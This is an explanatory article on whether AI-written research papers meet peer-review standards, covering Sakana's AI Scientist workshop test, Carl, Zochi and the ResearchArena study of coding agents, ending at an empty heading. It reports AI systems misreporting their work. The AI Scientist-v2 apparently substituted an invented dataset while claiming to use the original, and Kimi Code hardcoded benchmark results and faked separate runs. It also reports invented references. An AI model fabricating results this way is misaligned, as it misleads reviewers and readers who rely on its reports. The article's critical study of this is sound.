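# Can AI-written research papers meet peer-review standards? The evidence across disciplines

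## What does it mean for an AI-written paper to meet peer-review standards?

An AI-written research paper is one whose text comes mostly from a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In many such papers, software also produces the idea, the experiments and the analysis. Complete papers of this sort first appeared in 2024, and in 2025 the reviewers of a workshop, a small meeting attached to a larger conference, gave one of them scores high enough for acceptance. Whether these papers meet peer-review standards depends on the venue, on how much of the work people did, and on how many other papers someone discarded first.

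### How peer review works

In peer review, independent experts judge a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. An editor or conference organiser looks at each submission first and can reject it without sending it to reviewers, which researchers call a desk rejection. Otherwise, it goes to reviewers, usually two or more researchers in the same field, who write reports on its strengths and faults and, at conferences, also score it. Then someone senior (an editor at a journal, an "area chair" at a conference) weighs the reports and decides whether to accept the paper, often after the authors have had a chance to reply and revise.

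The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the three leading conferences in machine learning and is unusually open about its procedure. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR had reviewers bid on the papers they wanted to read, gave them about three weeks to write their reviews, and scheduled another three weeks of written discussion, in which authors could revise their papers and reviewers could change their minds. In its fact sheet for the previous year's meeting, ICLR (2025) reported that the average score rose from 4.78 before the discussion to 5.14 after it, so an author who cannot answer reviewers, whether a person or a program, lacks a real advantage.

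A paper can also fail at several stages. ICLR 2026 received 19,525 submissions and desk-rejected 779, some because they cited publications that do not exist, a familiar fault of language models. Authors withdrew another 5,042. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of all submissions, the rate it reports, and 39% of those that were neither desk-rejected nor withdrawn.

### Journals, main tracks and workshops

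Journals receive papers year-round and can take a long time to decide on them. At *Nature*, staff editors screen every submission, two or three reviewers read those that remain, and a paper typically goes through several rounds of review, according to the journal's editor (Skipper, 2021, *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*). *Nature* accepts about 8% of submissions, with a median of 321 days from submission to acceptance, according to journal figures relayed by Manusights, a company that advises authors.

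In computer science, however, the most prestigious venues are conferences, according to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). A conference has a fixed deadline and normally a single cycle of review. Its main track is selective, and papers accepted there count as full publications. In 2025, ICLR accepted 3,704 of 11,603 main-track submissions, or 32%. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) accepted 24.5% of 21,575 that year, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

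Workshops have a lower bar than main conference tracks. The ICLR workshop that received AI-generated papers in 2025, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", accepted about 70% of its submissions, according to Lu and colleagues. That is more than twice the main track's rate. Sakana AI, which ran the test, noted in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that workshop papers usually report preliminary findings and that many later become conference papers. The workshop's review also lacked the back-and-forth between reviewers and authors that a main track has.

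How much an acceptance shows depends on these rates. Suppose a team submits three papers, each with an average submission's chance of acceptance, and the three decisions are independent. The chance that at least one gets in is 97% at a venue that accepts 70% of submissions, and 69% at one that accepts 32%. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that even a mediocre graduate student would get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%. Acceptance rates are only a rough guide to difficulty, though, since they depend on who submits as well as on how strict the reviewers are.

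### How much of the work did the AI do?

An automated research system is a program that repeatedly calls language models and gives them tools for searching the literature and running code. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, divide research into stages that such systems cover to varying extents. A model proposes ideas, usually many, then searches the literature and drops those that resemble published work. It turns a remaining idea into a plan and then into code, runs the experiments, fixes the code when it crashes, and collects the results in tables and figures. Then it drafts the manuscript, adds citations, and often has another model criticise the draft before a final revision. Errors at one stage can carry over into later ones. Kong and colleagues note that code can run without crashing and still implement the wrong algorithm. The model that drafts the paper may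 then fluently describe an experiment that never took place.

People can step in at any of these points, and the less they do, the more autonomous the AI system is. Language editing involves the least autonomy: researchers do the research and write the paper, and a model corrects their prose. At the next level, a model does bounded tasks such as finding related papers or writing a piece of code. In a human-steered paper, the AI system writes most of the text while a person supplies the thesis, corrects errors or directs the revisions. In a fully automated paper, the AI system produces the idea, the research and the text, and people at most set the topic and choose which papers to submit.

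There is no agreed scale for how autonomous an AI research system is. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses six levels, from 0, where AI is an ordinary computational tool, to 5, where a system identifies important problems by itself. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, also use levels 0 to 5 but define them differently. King's level 3 is a system that chooses and runs experiments within a question people have set, while theirs is a chain of stages from idea to report. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has five levels, which track how control of the workflow and the authority to validate results pass from people to software. The levels are hard to apply even within one scheme. When a second coder re-rated ten systems for Ding and colleagues, using only abstracts, the two ratings of autonomy matched in only half the cases.

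It is more useful, then, to ask what the people did. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues coded, 21 involved a human at some point, in roles ranging from naming a topic to approving every step. Conferences have started to ask authors for the same information. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose whether a model proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, supplied key steps of a proof or interpreted the results. It only recommends disclosure when a model drafted parts of the paper or improved its readability. That priority seems right, because the source of the ideas and judgements matters more than the source of the sentences, although the policy relies on authors to report truthfully.

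An acceptance means little unless we know how autonomously the model worked. Suppose a model wrote every sentence of a paper. If a researcher supplied the thesis, noticed that the main experiment was wrong and told the model to redo it, the acceptance is evidence that a researcher with a good tool can publish, which hardly anyone doubts. It is evidence about the system itself if nobody intervened after naming the topic. Reviewers may see much the same manuscript in both cases.

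High autonomy does not guarantee quality either. King insists on reporting autonomy separately from reliability and from scientific significance, because a system that humans tightly restrict may make an important discovery, while a fully independent one may produce trivial or incorrect work.

Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers. A shortage of openly declared, fully automated papers there therefore partly reflects this policy, not just the ability of AI systems.

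### Accepted, correct, new, important

Even when the venue and the degree of autonomy are known, "good enough" can mean that reviewers accepted the paper, that it is free of errors, that it is new, or that it is important. People who argue about AI-written papers often switch between these meanings.

Whether a paper is accepted depends on the venue and on which reviewers happen to get it, and reviewers err and disagree. Acceptance matters mainly as evidence that the paper meets the other three standards, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the reviewers looked at.

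Reviewers often do little to check whether a paper is correct. ICLR asks them to determine whether a paper's results are correct and scientifically rigorous, but does not require them to read the supplementary material. Most review is manuscript-only review, in which the reviewer reads the text but does not check it against the code, data and logs behind it. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the technical report on the system that wrote the 2025 workshop paper, the system's developers examined the code and found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data for the paper's model. Such an overlap can make test results unreliable, because the model has already seen many of the answers. The paper had still scored above the workshop's threshold. A correct paper can also fail review, since reviewers can reject it for being dull.

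Novelty needs a separate check, but only 9 of the 24 systems in Ding and colleagues' sample report any method for verifying it. A literature search can reveal that an idea closely resembles a published one, but it cannot show whether an unfamiliar idea is any good. Ding and colleagues cite two experiments by Si and colleagues. In one, expert reviewers who did not know the source of each idea rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In the other, Si and colleagues had such ideas carried out, and ideas with high novelty ratings did not hold up. Apparent novelty at the proposal stage is thus a fairly weak sign that a finished paper will add to knowledge.

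Venues differ most on how important a paper must be. *Nature* looks for work that Skipper describes as "of outstanding scientific importance", with a conclusion that interests readers across disciplines. PLOS ONE, a large journal that covers most of science, judges validity and method, deliberately excludes perceived significance, and welcomes replications and null results. ICLR falls between the two. Its reviewers ask whether a paper contributes new knowledge of sufficient value, but the paper need not beat the best existing results. A careful replication by an AI system could therefore meet the standard of one respectable venue and be rejected without peer review at another.

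AI-written papers may be more likely than human-written ones to meet some of these standards but fail others. When people wrote every paper, a fluent and properly formatted manuscript was at least weak evidence that its authors knew their subject. Language models can easily produce such manuscripts, and Kong and colleagues warn that fluent manuscripts can conceal unsupported claims.

### The papers nobody sees

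Showing or submitting only the best of many generated papers makes a system look better than it is. This selection effect can be very large. Suppose a system writes an acceptable paper one time in ten. If it writes twenty papers and an expert reads them all and submits the best, the submission is unacceptable only if all twenty papers are, which happens with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The submitted paper is therefore acceptable about 88% of the time, compared with 10% for a paper taken at random from the same system's output.

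If each paper is acceptable with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least one of *n* papers is acceptable with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that writes twenty papers therefore has about a 50% chance of producing at least one acceptable paper, even if each paper has only a 3.4% chance of being acceptable.

The 88% figure holds only if the expert judges every paper correctly. If the expert instead approves 80% of the acceptable papers and 20% of the others, then out of a hundred papers, ten of them acceptable, the expert approves eight acceptable papers and eighteen unacceptable ones. About 31% of the approved papers (8 of 26) are therefore acceptable. That is still about three times the system's own rate of 10%, and the whole gain comes from the expert's selection.

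A team can also get a bad paper accepted by luck if it submits enough of them. If reviewers wrongly accept one bad paper in ten, a team that submits twenty has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

For the 2025 workshop test, the team picked three of about forty ideas the system produced, had the system run each one several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each. *The AI Scientist-v2* states openly that this tested whether at least one paper could pass, "not what fraction of the time it can do so". Lu and colleagues defend the filtering on the ground that it altered no paper, since without it the same manuscripts would have existed, along with others, at a greater total cost. This is right about authorship, but it doesn't show how good the system's papers usually are, and it leaves out the work reviewers would have to do without the filter. Kong and colleagues put the price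 of an automated paper at as little as $15, so twenty might cost $300. If all twenty went to a conference that gives every paper three reviews, people would have to write sixty reviews to find, on average, two acceptable papers. ICLR has capped submissions to its 2027 meeting at twenty per author, largely to stop people from flooding it with poor papers.

Readers can correct for selection only if the developers say how many papers they generated and how they chose among them. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues coded, 16 came with a disclosure of how results were selected. For the other eight, readers can't tell whether the paper presented was the only one generated or the best of many.

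## Which papers written by AI systems have human reviewers accepted?

In 2025, three companies reported that human reviewers had accepted computer-science papers written by their AI systems. The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built with university researchers, wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. Autoscience Institute's Carl wrote several papers that workshops accepted. Intology's Zochi wrote most of a paper that a leading conference accepted for its main track. Zochi's paper met the highest standard, but people did more of the work on it than on the paper with the least human help, which passed only at a workshop.

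### How The AI Scientist works

The AI Scientist runs on existing language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An early version started from code that people had written for a particular topic, but the version that wrote the workshop papers needed only a broad theme and wrote its own code.

Each idea starts as a short abstract with a problem, a method and an expected result. Before running any experiments, the system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, to check whether the idea is new.

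The experiments run in four stages. The system first gets a simple version of the idea working. It then tunes the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Next it runs the main experiments. Finally, it runs ablations, changing or removing one component at a time to see how much each contributes.

Research code often fails on the first try, so the system makes many attempts within each stage and arranges them in a tree. Each node of the tree is one attempt, and Lu and colleagues describe how the tree grows:

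1. A model writes a plan and the code for it, and the system runs the code for up to an hour.
2. If the code crashes, the system saves the error message and marks the node as buggy.
3. If the code runs, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images criticises the plots. A missing legend or a misleading axis also makes the node buggy.
4. The system picks several nodes and adds a new attempt below each. Below a buggy node, the new attempt is a repair. Below a working node, it is a refinement, and a model chooses which working nodes look most promising.

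At the end of each stage, a model picks the best node, which becomes the root of the next stage's tree. In the workshop run, the system had a budget of 21 nodes for the first stage and 12 for each of the others, a total of 57 attempts, and always prioritized repairing failed code. It can also repeat an experiment with different random starting points, because a single training run may look good by luck.

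A search that favours experiments with good results will also favour those whose good results come from bugs. Lu and colleagues found such bugs in some of the system's language-modelling experiments, where the code leaked parts of the text that the model was supposed to predict.

In the writing phase, a model drafts the manuscript from the system's notes and plots. It searches for literature in up to 20 rounds and has to justify each citation. An image-reading model then checks that the captions match the figures, and the first model revises the draft. For the workshop, the model was instructed to report results truthfully and told that negative or inconclusive findings were valid contributions. Finally, another component, the Automated Reviewer, scores the paper.

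The whole process takes between several hours and about 15 hours. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and one of the project's leaders, told Scientific American that a paper cost around $140. The earlier version, which worked from human-written code, cost $10 to $15 per paper.

The *Nature* article mainly describes a setup that uses Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The workshop submissions predate that model, so weaker models must have written them.

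### The workshop test

Sakana AI ran its test with permission from ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invites papers about how deep learning fails in practice. Its reviewers read 43 papers, three of them by The AI Scientist. They knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might have.

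People filtered the system's output heavily before submission. The 2025 technical report mentioned about forty ideas, but Lu and colleagues' supplement gives a total of 161. Two of the submitted papers came from a pool of 25 ideas in core machine learning, and the third came from 136 ideas for practical applications. People checked whether an idea suited the workshop and was within the system's abilities, then whether the code ran and tested the idea, and finally whether the manuscript was free of broken citations, missing figures and similar faults. The table shows the number of attempts behind each paper and the scores listed in Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment*.

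| Subject of the paper | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Reviewers' scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training penalty meant to help networks combine familiar parts | 8 | 24 | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Detecting crop pests in images | 16 | 6 | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
| Wrong labels in training data and their effect on a model's confidence | 6 | 7 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

The paper that passed was one of 24 write-ups of a single experimental attempt, which was itself one of eight. Nobody edited the code or text of any of the three papers. For the pest paper, however, people gave the system more guidance than a broad theme. They also chose several real-world datasets and rewrote the prompt to steer the system towards fields such as agriculture and public health.

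The successful paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network with this ability can work out a new arithmetic expression made up of numbers and operations from its training data. The AI Scientist proposed penalising a network during training whenever its internal representation changed sharply from one step of the expression to the next. The experiments used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The paper reported that the penalty did not improve generalisation and sometimes made the network worse.

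Its average score of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold and put it in the top 45% of submissions, but the workshop never formally accepted it. Sakana AI had agreed in advance to withdraw all three papers whatever the reviewers decided, because researchers had not yet settled whether such work should appear alongside human papers. The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, their final decision on the paper, but said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

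*Nature* published an article about The AI Scientist in March 2026, but people wrote it, so it does not count as another accepted paper written by the system.

### What the reviewers missed

The reviewers recognised some of the paper's weaknesses. They wanted a clearer explanation of why the penalty should help, and tests on newer kinds of network and a wider range of tasks.

The reviewers seem to have missed a more basic problem. The code applied the penalty to the network's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol as it enters the network. The manuscript was unclear about this, and a reader could easily think the penalty applied to the hidden state, the network's running record of the symbols it has processed. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 summarised the method that way, so the most favourable review apparently rested on a misunderstanding. Another reviewer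 gave it a 6 but chose a confidence rating that means the reviewer quite likely "did not understand central parts of the paper".

The training and test data overlapped by 57% because the program drew both sets at random from the same generator and never checked for duplicates. This flaw is especially damaging in a paper about how networks handle new combinations.

The paper also had smaller mistakes. It credited the LSTM to a 2016 work by Goodfellow and colleagues, although Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced it in 1997. Some captions and interpretations of results were inaccurate.

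Sakana AI's own researchers reviewed all three papers as if for ICLR's main track and would have accepted none. They judged the successful paper borderline even for a workshop.

Critics often object that the team chose a workshop that welcomes negative results. Sakana AI replies that science needs places to publish them, because researchers otherwise report only their successes. That is a good defence of the workshop, but a negative result is informative only if the idea was plausible and the test was sound. The paper gave little reason to expect the penalty to work, and its tests largely used examples the network had already seen.

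### How much can three submissions show?

With a 70% acceptance rate, a team that submits three average papers can expect about two acceptances. If the decisions are independent, the chance of one acceptance or none is

0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.027 + 0.189 ≈ 0.22.

The AI Scientist's three papers therefore did somewhat worse than average, but three average submissions would do as badly about 22% of the time.

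The result also gives little information about the system's true success rate. The standard 95% confidence interval for one acceptance in three submissions is about 1% to 91%. There would be only a 2.5% chance of getting at least one acceptance if the true rate were at the lower limit, and the same chance of getting one or none if it were at the upper limit.

Even this interval applies only to papers that people had picked, not to the system's unfiltered output.

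### The critics and the authors' reply

Few critics dispute that the paper passed peer review, but they doubt that this meant much, given the workshop's acceptance rate. Some also see little new in the system. Maria Liakata, who studies natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Scientific American that the approach was "without any real novelty". Her criticism concerns the program, which chains together existing models, and it could still write good papers without being novel.

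Other runs of the same system produced more worrying results. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues added noise to a dataset so that near-perfect accuracy was impossible, then gave it to The AI Scientist-v2. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), the system reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%. It seems to have invented a dataset, analyzed that instead, and written in the paper that it had used the original. Shah wants journals and conferences to check the code and logs behind AI-written papers, which would expose such substitutions.

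The developers concede much of this. Clune called the papers "okay but not great" and said the system had some creative ideas but struggled to carry them out. In their supplement, Lu and colleagues advise against taking the scientific content at face value and suggest treating the papers as hints for human researchers to follow up. They also report that separate runs often produce very similar ideas.

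On novelty, Lu and colleagues point out that the system once proposed an idea very close to one a human team later published in the journal *Physica D*. The human team carried it out better, and Lu and colleagues call the case anecdotal. It still shows that the system can propose something experts consider worth doing. But the early version generated about fifty ideas in a run, so one good match is weak evidence of the typical idea's quality.

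Their main reply is that AI systems will improve. In machine learning, they argue, methods that barely work often become very good within a few years, and the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has been doubling about every seven months. This forecast may well be right, and the critics' points about one workshop do not refute it, but the workshop test cannot support it because it measured the system's performance at only one point in time.

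### Carl

Autoscience announced its results first. On 3 March 2025, AI News' *Autoscience Carl: The first AI scientist writing peer-reviewed papers* (2025) reported that ICLR's Tiny Papers track had accepted papers by Carl, Autoscience's AI system. Reviewers accepted three of Carl's four submissions. Unlike Sakana AI's reviewers, they did not know that an AI system was involved.

Undark says that human input to these papers varied. The most specific account comes from Sakana AI, a competitor of Autoscience. Citing Autoscience's own technical report, Sakana AI says that people wrote the related-work section, polished the language, and edited the citations and formatting. By that account, Carl's papers were not fully automated, although the system may have produced the ideas and experiments. Both companies can therefore claim to have been first, Autoscience because its papers were accepted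 earlier and Sakana AI because nobody edited its paper.

Sakana AI adds that the Tiny Papers track has lower requirements than most workshops, and that Carl's reviewers on average recommended rejection. If so, the papers were accepted more because the track aims to be inclusive than because the reviewers liked them.

Autoscience later reported that an improved version of Carl had written a full-length paper that an ICLR workshop accepted (Buntz, 2025, *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*). The paper shows how to predict whether a language model will refuse a request from the model's internal state at the very start of processing, with a reported accuracy of 93.1%. The company says that people made only minor edits to citations and formatting. If so, the paper was almost fully automated, and its acceptance at an ordinary workshop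 makes it Carl's best result.

Autoscience also argued that its record was better than Sakana AI's because Carl had a higher acceptance rate and its papers had gone through meta-review. The second point is fair, since The AI Scientist's paper never went through meta-review. But the difference in acceptance rates means very little, because the two companies submitted only seven papers between them, four of which were accepted. If it made no difference which system wrote a paper, Carl would still get at least three of the four acceptances 37% of the time. The venues also had different standards.

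It is unclear how many papers Carl wrote besides these four. Eliot Cowan, Autoscience's chief executive, told Buntz that the company sometimes generates more papers than its staff can read, so it probably chose which ones to submit.

### Zochi

In 2025, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted Zochi's paper on weaknesses in the safeguards that stop language models from giving harmful answers. ACL's annual meeting is the leading conference on language technology, and was the strongest venue to accept a declared AI-written paper that year. It accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions for the main conference, or about 20%, and another 1,392 for a secondary collection called Findings (ACL, 2025).

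Intology reported in *Zochi publishes a paper* that Zochi's paper received a meta-review score of 4, placing it in the top 8.2% of submissions. The company submitted only this one paper. Its high score makes a lucky acceptance less likely than a borderline score would, but one acceptance from one submission is compatible with almost any success rate.

Intology says that people supplied only the general research area, and that Zochi chose the direction, devised and implemented the method, ran the experiments and wrote the text. But its staff also:

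- made the figures and corrected the formatting and small errors in the writing;
- checked all the results and code before submission, over several rounds of internal review;
- answered the reviewers and wrote the rebuttal, without using Zochi.

Of the human contributions, checking the code and writing the rebuttal probably mattered most. Sakana AI submitted its successful paper with a serious data flaw of a kind that careful code checking should catch. Answers to reviewers can also change scores, and Intology's researchers wrote the answers for Zochi's paper. That paper is therefore better described as lightly steered by humans than as fully automated, even if every idea in it came from Zochi.

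It is also unclear how much people contributed to the ideas in Zochi's ACL paper. Zochi had earlier written a preliminary version of the paper, which an ICLR workshop accepted. Lu and colleagues, who compete with Intology, say that Intology presented its workshop papers as a collaboration between people and AI, and that people steered the system's experiments. Intology says that it used a much improved system for the ACL paper. Both accounts could be true, in which case some human guidance from the first version may have carried over into the second. Settling this would require a record of what people told the system at each step.

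The acceptance of Zochi's paper is nonetheless good evidence that an AI system can do most of the work on a paper that meets main-track standards, something Sakana AI's test could not show. The acceptance is weaker evidence about what a system can do alone.

### Later acceptances and the rules on AI authorship

Most declared acceptances after Zochi's have been at venues created for AI authors. Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, accepted 48 papers. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), language models reviewed every submission, and human experts then assessed only the 79 with the highest scores. A system called Denario produced one of the accepted papers, which *The Denario project* (2025) counts as one of only five that were fully AI-generated. Acceptance at Agents4Science is a different kind of evidence because AI reviewers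 did the first round of selection.

Rules at the established conferences discourage researchers from openly submitting AI-written papers. The two main policies that ICLR published for 2026 are worded more loosely than the ban that Sui, its workshop chair, described. Authors must disclose any use of a language model and remain responsible for everything in the paper, and breaking these rules can lead to desk rejection. Someone who disclosed that a model wrote the whole paper and took responsibility for it might seem to comply with this wording. But few researchers are likely to test this when a senior organiser says such papers are not allowed.

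Complaints about suspected AI-generated submissions grew in the autumn of 2025, and ICLR (2025) responded in November by restating both policies. An analysis reported in Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) found that very few submissions were entirely AI-written and only 9% had more than half their text written by AI. It classed 21% of the peer reviews as fully AI-generated, so by 2026 acceptance at a leading conference no longer guaranteed that people had written all the reviews.

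NeurIPS went further in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. NeurIPS (2026) required people to write these papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. Its main programme has a different policy. To enforce the rule, the organisers used Pangram, an AI-text detector that estimates the probability that a model wrote each passage of a paper. They desk-rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) and required evidence of human writing for another 123, which otherwise risked rejection. Of the desk-rejected submissions, 22 came with a denial of AI use or with no declaration.

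These rules distort the public record. Companies that want to test their systems openly need special permission and may have to withdraw the papers afterwards, as Sakana AI did. Authors who only want a publication have a reason to hide how much a model wrote. The known acceptances therefore come mostly from a few companies that wanted publicity for their systems.

Reviewers may have accepted more undeclared AI-written papers than declared ones. NeurIPS mentions that the detector Pangram classed about 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated, or around fifty if it tested all 5,355. Audits put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%, so at most about five of these would be errors. Reviewers have therefore probably accepted dozens of undeclared, largely AI-written papers into ICLR's main track.

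Those papers can't be counted as successes of automated research, however, because a detector identifies only who wrote the text. A researcher may have had the idea, run the experiments and left only the writing to a model. In its 123 doubtful cases, NeurIPS asked authors for a version history showing the paper before and after they used AI. Similar histories for the accepted ICLR papers, along with experiment logs, would show whether any were fully automated.

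## How good are AI-written papers when nobody picks the best ones?

The acceptances described so far came after people had chosen which papers to submit, so they are weak evidence of how good a typical AI-written paper is. Several research groups have since assessed all or nearly all of the papers an AI system wrote. These papers usually look like real research, but few or none would get into a leading conference's main track. Most have thin experiments, and many misreport what the system did.

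Beel and colleagues ran an early independent test of the 2024 version of The AI Scientist. According to Sachs (2026), in *AI researchers are coming*, the system took about 3.5 hours and $6 to $15 per paper, while the team thought an undergraduate would need at least 20 hours for the same work. The papers had incomplete sections, few or outdated references, and wrong or invented numbers. The team compared them to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". That system is two generations old, but later ones still have several of the same faults.

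### How ResearchArena works

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most systematic test so far, using a set-up called ResearchArena. The Cornell University team used three general-purpose coding agents rather than building a specialised research system. Coding agents are language models that can run code and use other tools over many steps. The three were Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.5.

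Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, from compiler optimisation to computer vision, for a total of 117 papers. The agents handled every stage from the idea to the manuscript. A short guideline for each stage listed what to produce but left the research to the agent, which could criticise and revise its own work. The average time per paper ranged from 4 hours for Kimi Code to 13 hours for Claude Code. The whole run cost about $1,000, or roughly $9 per paper.

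Zhang and colleagues kept all 117 papers and assessed each one in three ways:

- **Manuscript-only review.** The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public AI reviewer, read the manuscript and scored it from 0 to 10 on ICLR's scale.
- **Artifact-aware review.** All three agents reviewed every paper, with access to the code, logs and result files behind it. This produced 351 reviews.
- **Human inspection.** Two of the study's authors read each paper together, compared it with its files, and looked at the AI reviews.

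### A score that matches the average human submission

To put the manuscript-only scores in context, Zhang and colleagues had the Stanford reviewer score 200 human-written submissions to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. They also scored 102 papers by FARS, a far more expensive automated system from Analemma. The Stanford reviewer's output does not include a verdict, so they read each review and judged whether it leaned towards acceptance.

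| Papers | Number | Manuscript-only score | Reviews leaning towards acceptance | Artifact-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, accepted | 100 | 5.59 | 76% | – |
| ICLR, rejected | 100 | 5.34 | 52% | – |
| ICLR, average submission | 200 | 5.42 | 60% | – |
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 | 41% | 4.60 |
| FARS | 102 | 5.06 | 22% | – |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 | 13% | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 | 5% | 3.38 |

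The figures for the average submission weight accepted and rejected ICLR papers by the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. On this measure, Claude Code's $9 papers match the average human submission.

The Stanford reviewer can barely tell good papers from bad ones, which makes that result much less remarkable. It scored the accepted human-written papers only 0.25 points above the rejected ones, while human reviewers of the same papers put the two groups 1.52 points apart. If its scores in each group roughly follow a bell curve, it would rate a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

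Whether its reviews lean towards acceptance or rejection is hardly more informative. They classify 76% of accepted papers and 48% of rejected papers correctly. The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, is 62%, again compared with 50% for guessing.

With 39 papers, the margin of error on Claude Code's average of 5.45 is about 0.2 points either way, so that average is compatible with the averages for both rejected and accepted human papers. Although the average scores are level, the reviews leaned towards acceptance for 41% of Claude Code's papers, compared with 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected.

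### What changed when reviewers saw the files

In the artifact-aware review, scores were lower by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code, which left Claude Code and Codex almost equal. Only one of the 117 papers, a Claude Code paper on computer vision, averaged at least 6, and the reviewing agents' instructions set the acceptance threshold at 8.

The files often exposed faults that weren't visible in the manuscripts, but the drop in scores is poor evidence of this because the reviewers changed too. As a reviewer, Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. Kimi Code's average for Claude Code's papers was 6.2, well above the Stanford reviewer's 5.45, even though Kimi Code could see the files. With three reviewers like Kimi Code, scores would have risen instead. To isolate the effect of the files, the same agents would have to score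 each paper both with and without them.

The human inspection is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top venue. This was their own judgement, since nobody submitted the papers anywhere, and they knew that agents had written them. But they concentrated on faults that anyone can check, such as a number in a table that doesn't match the results file or a cited work that doesn't exist.

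### How the papers failed

Zhang and colleagues sorted the main problems into fabricated results, underpowered experiments and departures from the plan.

| Share of papers with the problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or methods that do not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
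| Departures from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| *Experiments planned per paper* | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

Results count as fabricated here if the reported numbers differ from the recorded ones, or if the paper describes components or settings that the code lacks. This covers everything from a wrong setting in the text to invented results. In one extreme case, Kimi Code wrote the benchmark results for a paper on adapting image classifiers directly into the program, which then drew random numbers around those values to imitate separate runs. The category for references is also broad and includes real works cited with wrong authors or other incorrect details.

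Codex's main weakness was underpowered experiments, which are too small to support the paper's conclusion, for instance because they use a single small dataset where the field expects several. Codex often called its papers pilot or feasibility studies, which was honest but left them with little to report. One introduced a test set of just 12 programming questions, and the Stanford reviewer gave it 6.3, higher than the average for accepted human papers.

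An agent departs from its plan when it leaves out comparisons or analyses it had intended to run. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them, and it predictably left out the most. The agents also tended to choose convenient tools. Even for operating-system design, where researchers usually write in C, they used only Python and shell scripts.

"The Algebra of Compiler Passes", a Claude Code paper, shows how hard these faults can be to see. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions and applies a series of optimisations, or passes, as it does so. The paper examined whether the order of the passes matters and whether repeating one changes anything. It reported experiments on 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported results for only 20. Many of the programs were artificial, and some of the references were wrong.

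The Stanford reviewer gave this paper 5.6, the same as the average accepted human paper. Access to the files evidently helps only if the reviewer uses it well. The artifact-aware reviewers could have counted the programs themselves, but they gave the paper 5.33, one of their highest scores among the 117.

Another Claude Code paper examined methods for inferring cause and effect from data. These methods rest on assumptions that may fail, and the paper found that the data can reveal failures of some kinds of assumption much more reliably than others. Zhang and colleagues considered this a useful observation but thought the evidence too weak and disorganised for a convincing paper.

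They did not audit any human papers in the same way. Human authors also misreport settings and garble references, so some of these rates would look less alarming compared with the rates for human papers. But it is hard to believe that 77% of human papers at a good conference have results or methods that contradict their own files.

### Does faster hardware help?

The agents might have run small experiments because they had only one mid-range graphics processor, an Nvidia A6000. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had Codex repeat the eight topics that require a graphics processor, this time using Nvidia's much faster H100 hardware. Codex again wrote three papers per topic with the same budget. The average artifact-aware score fell from about 4.5 to 4.26. It rose on three topics, fell on four and stayed the same on one.

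A drop this small could be chance, but there is no sign that faster hardware helped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents are limited mainly by their ability to design experiments. This seems right for Codex, but it may be less true of the other two agents, which were not rerun. Codex planned the fewest experiments, so it had the least use for extra speed.

### What zero in 117 implies

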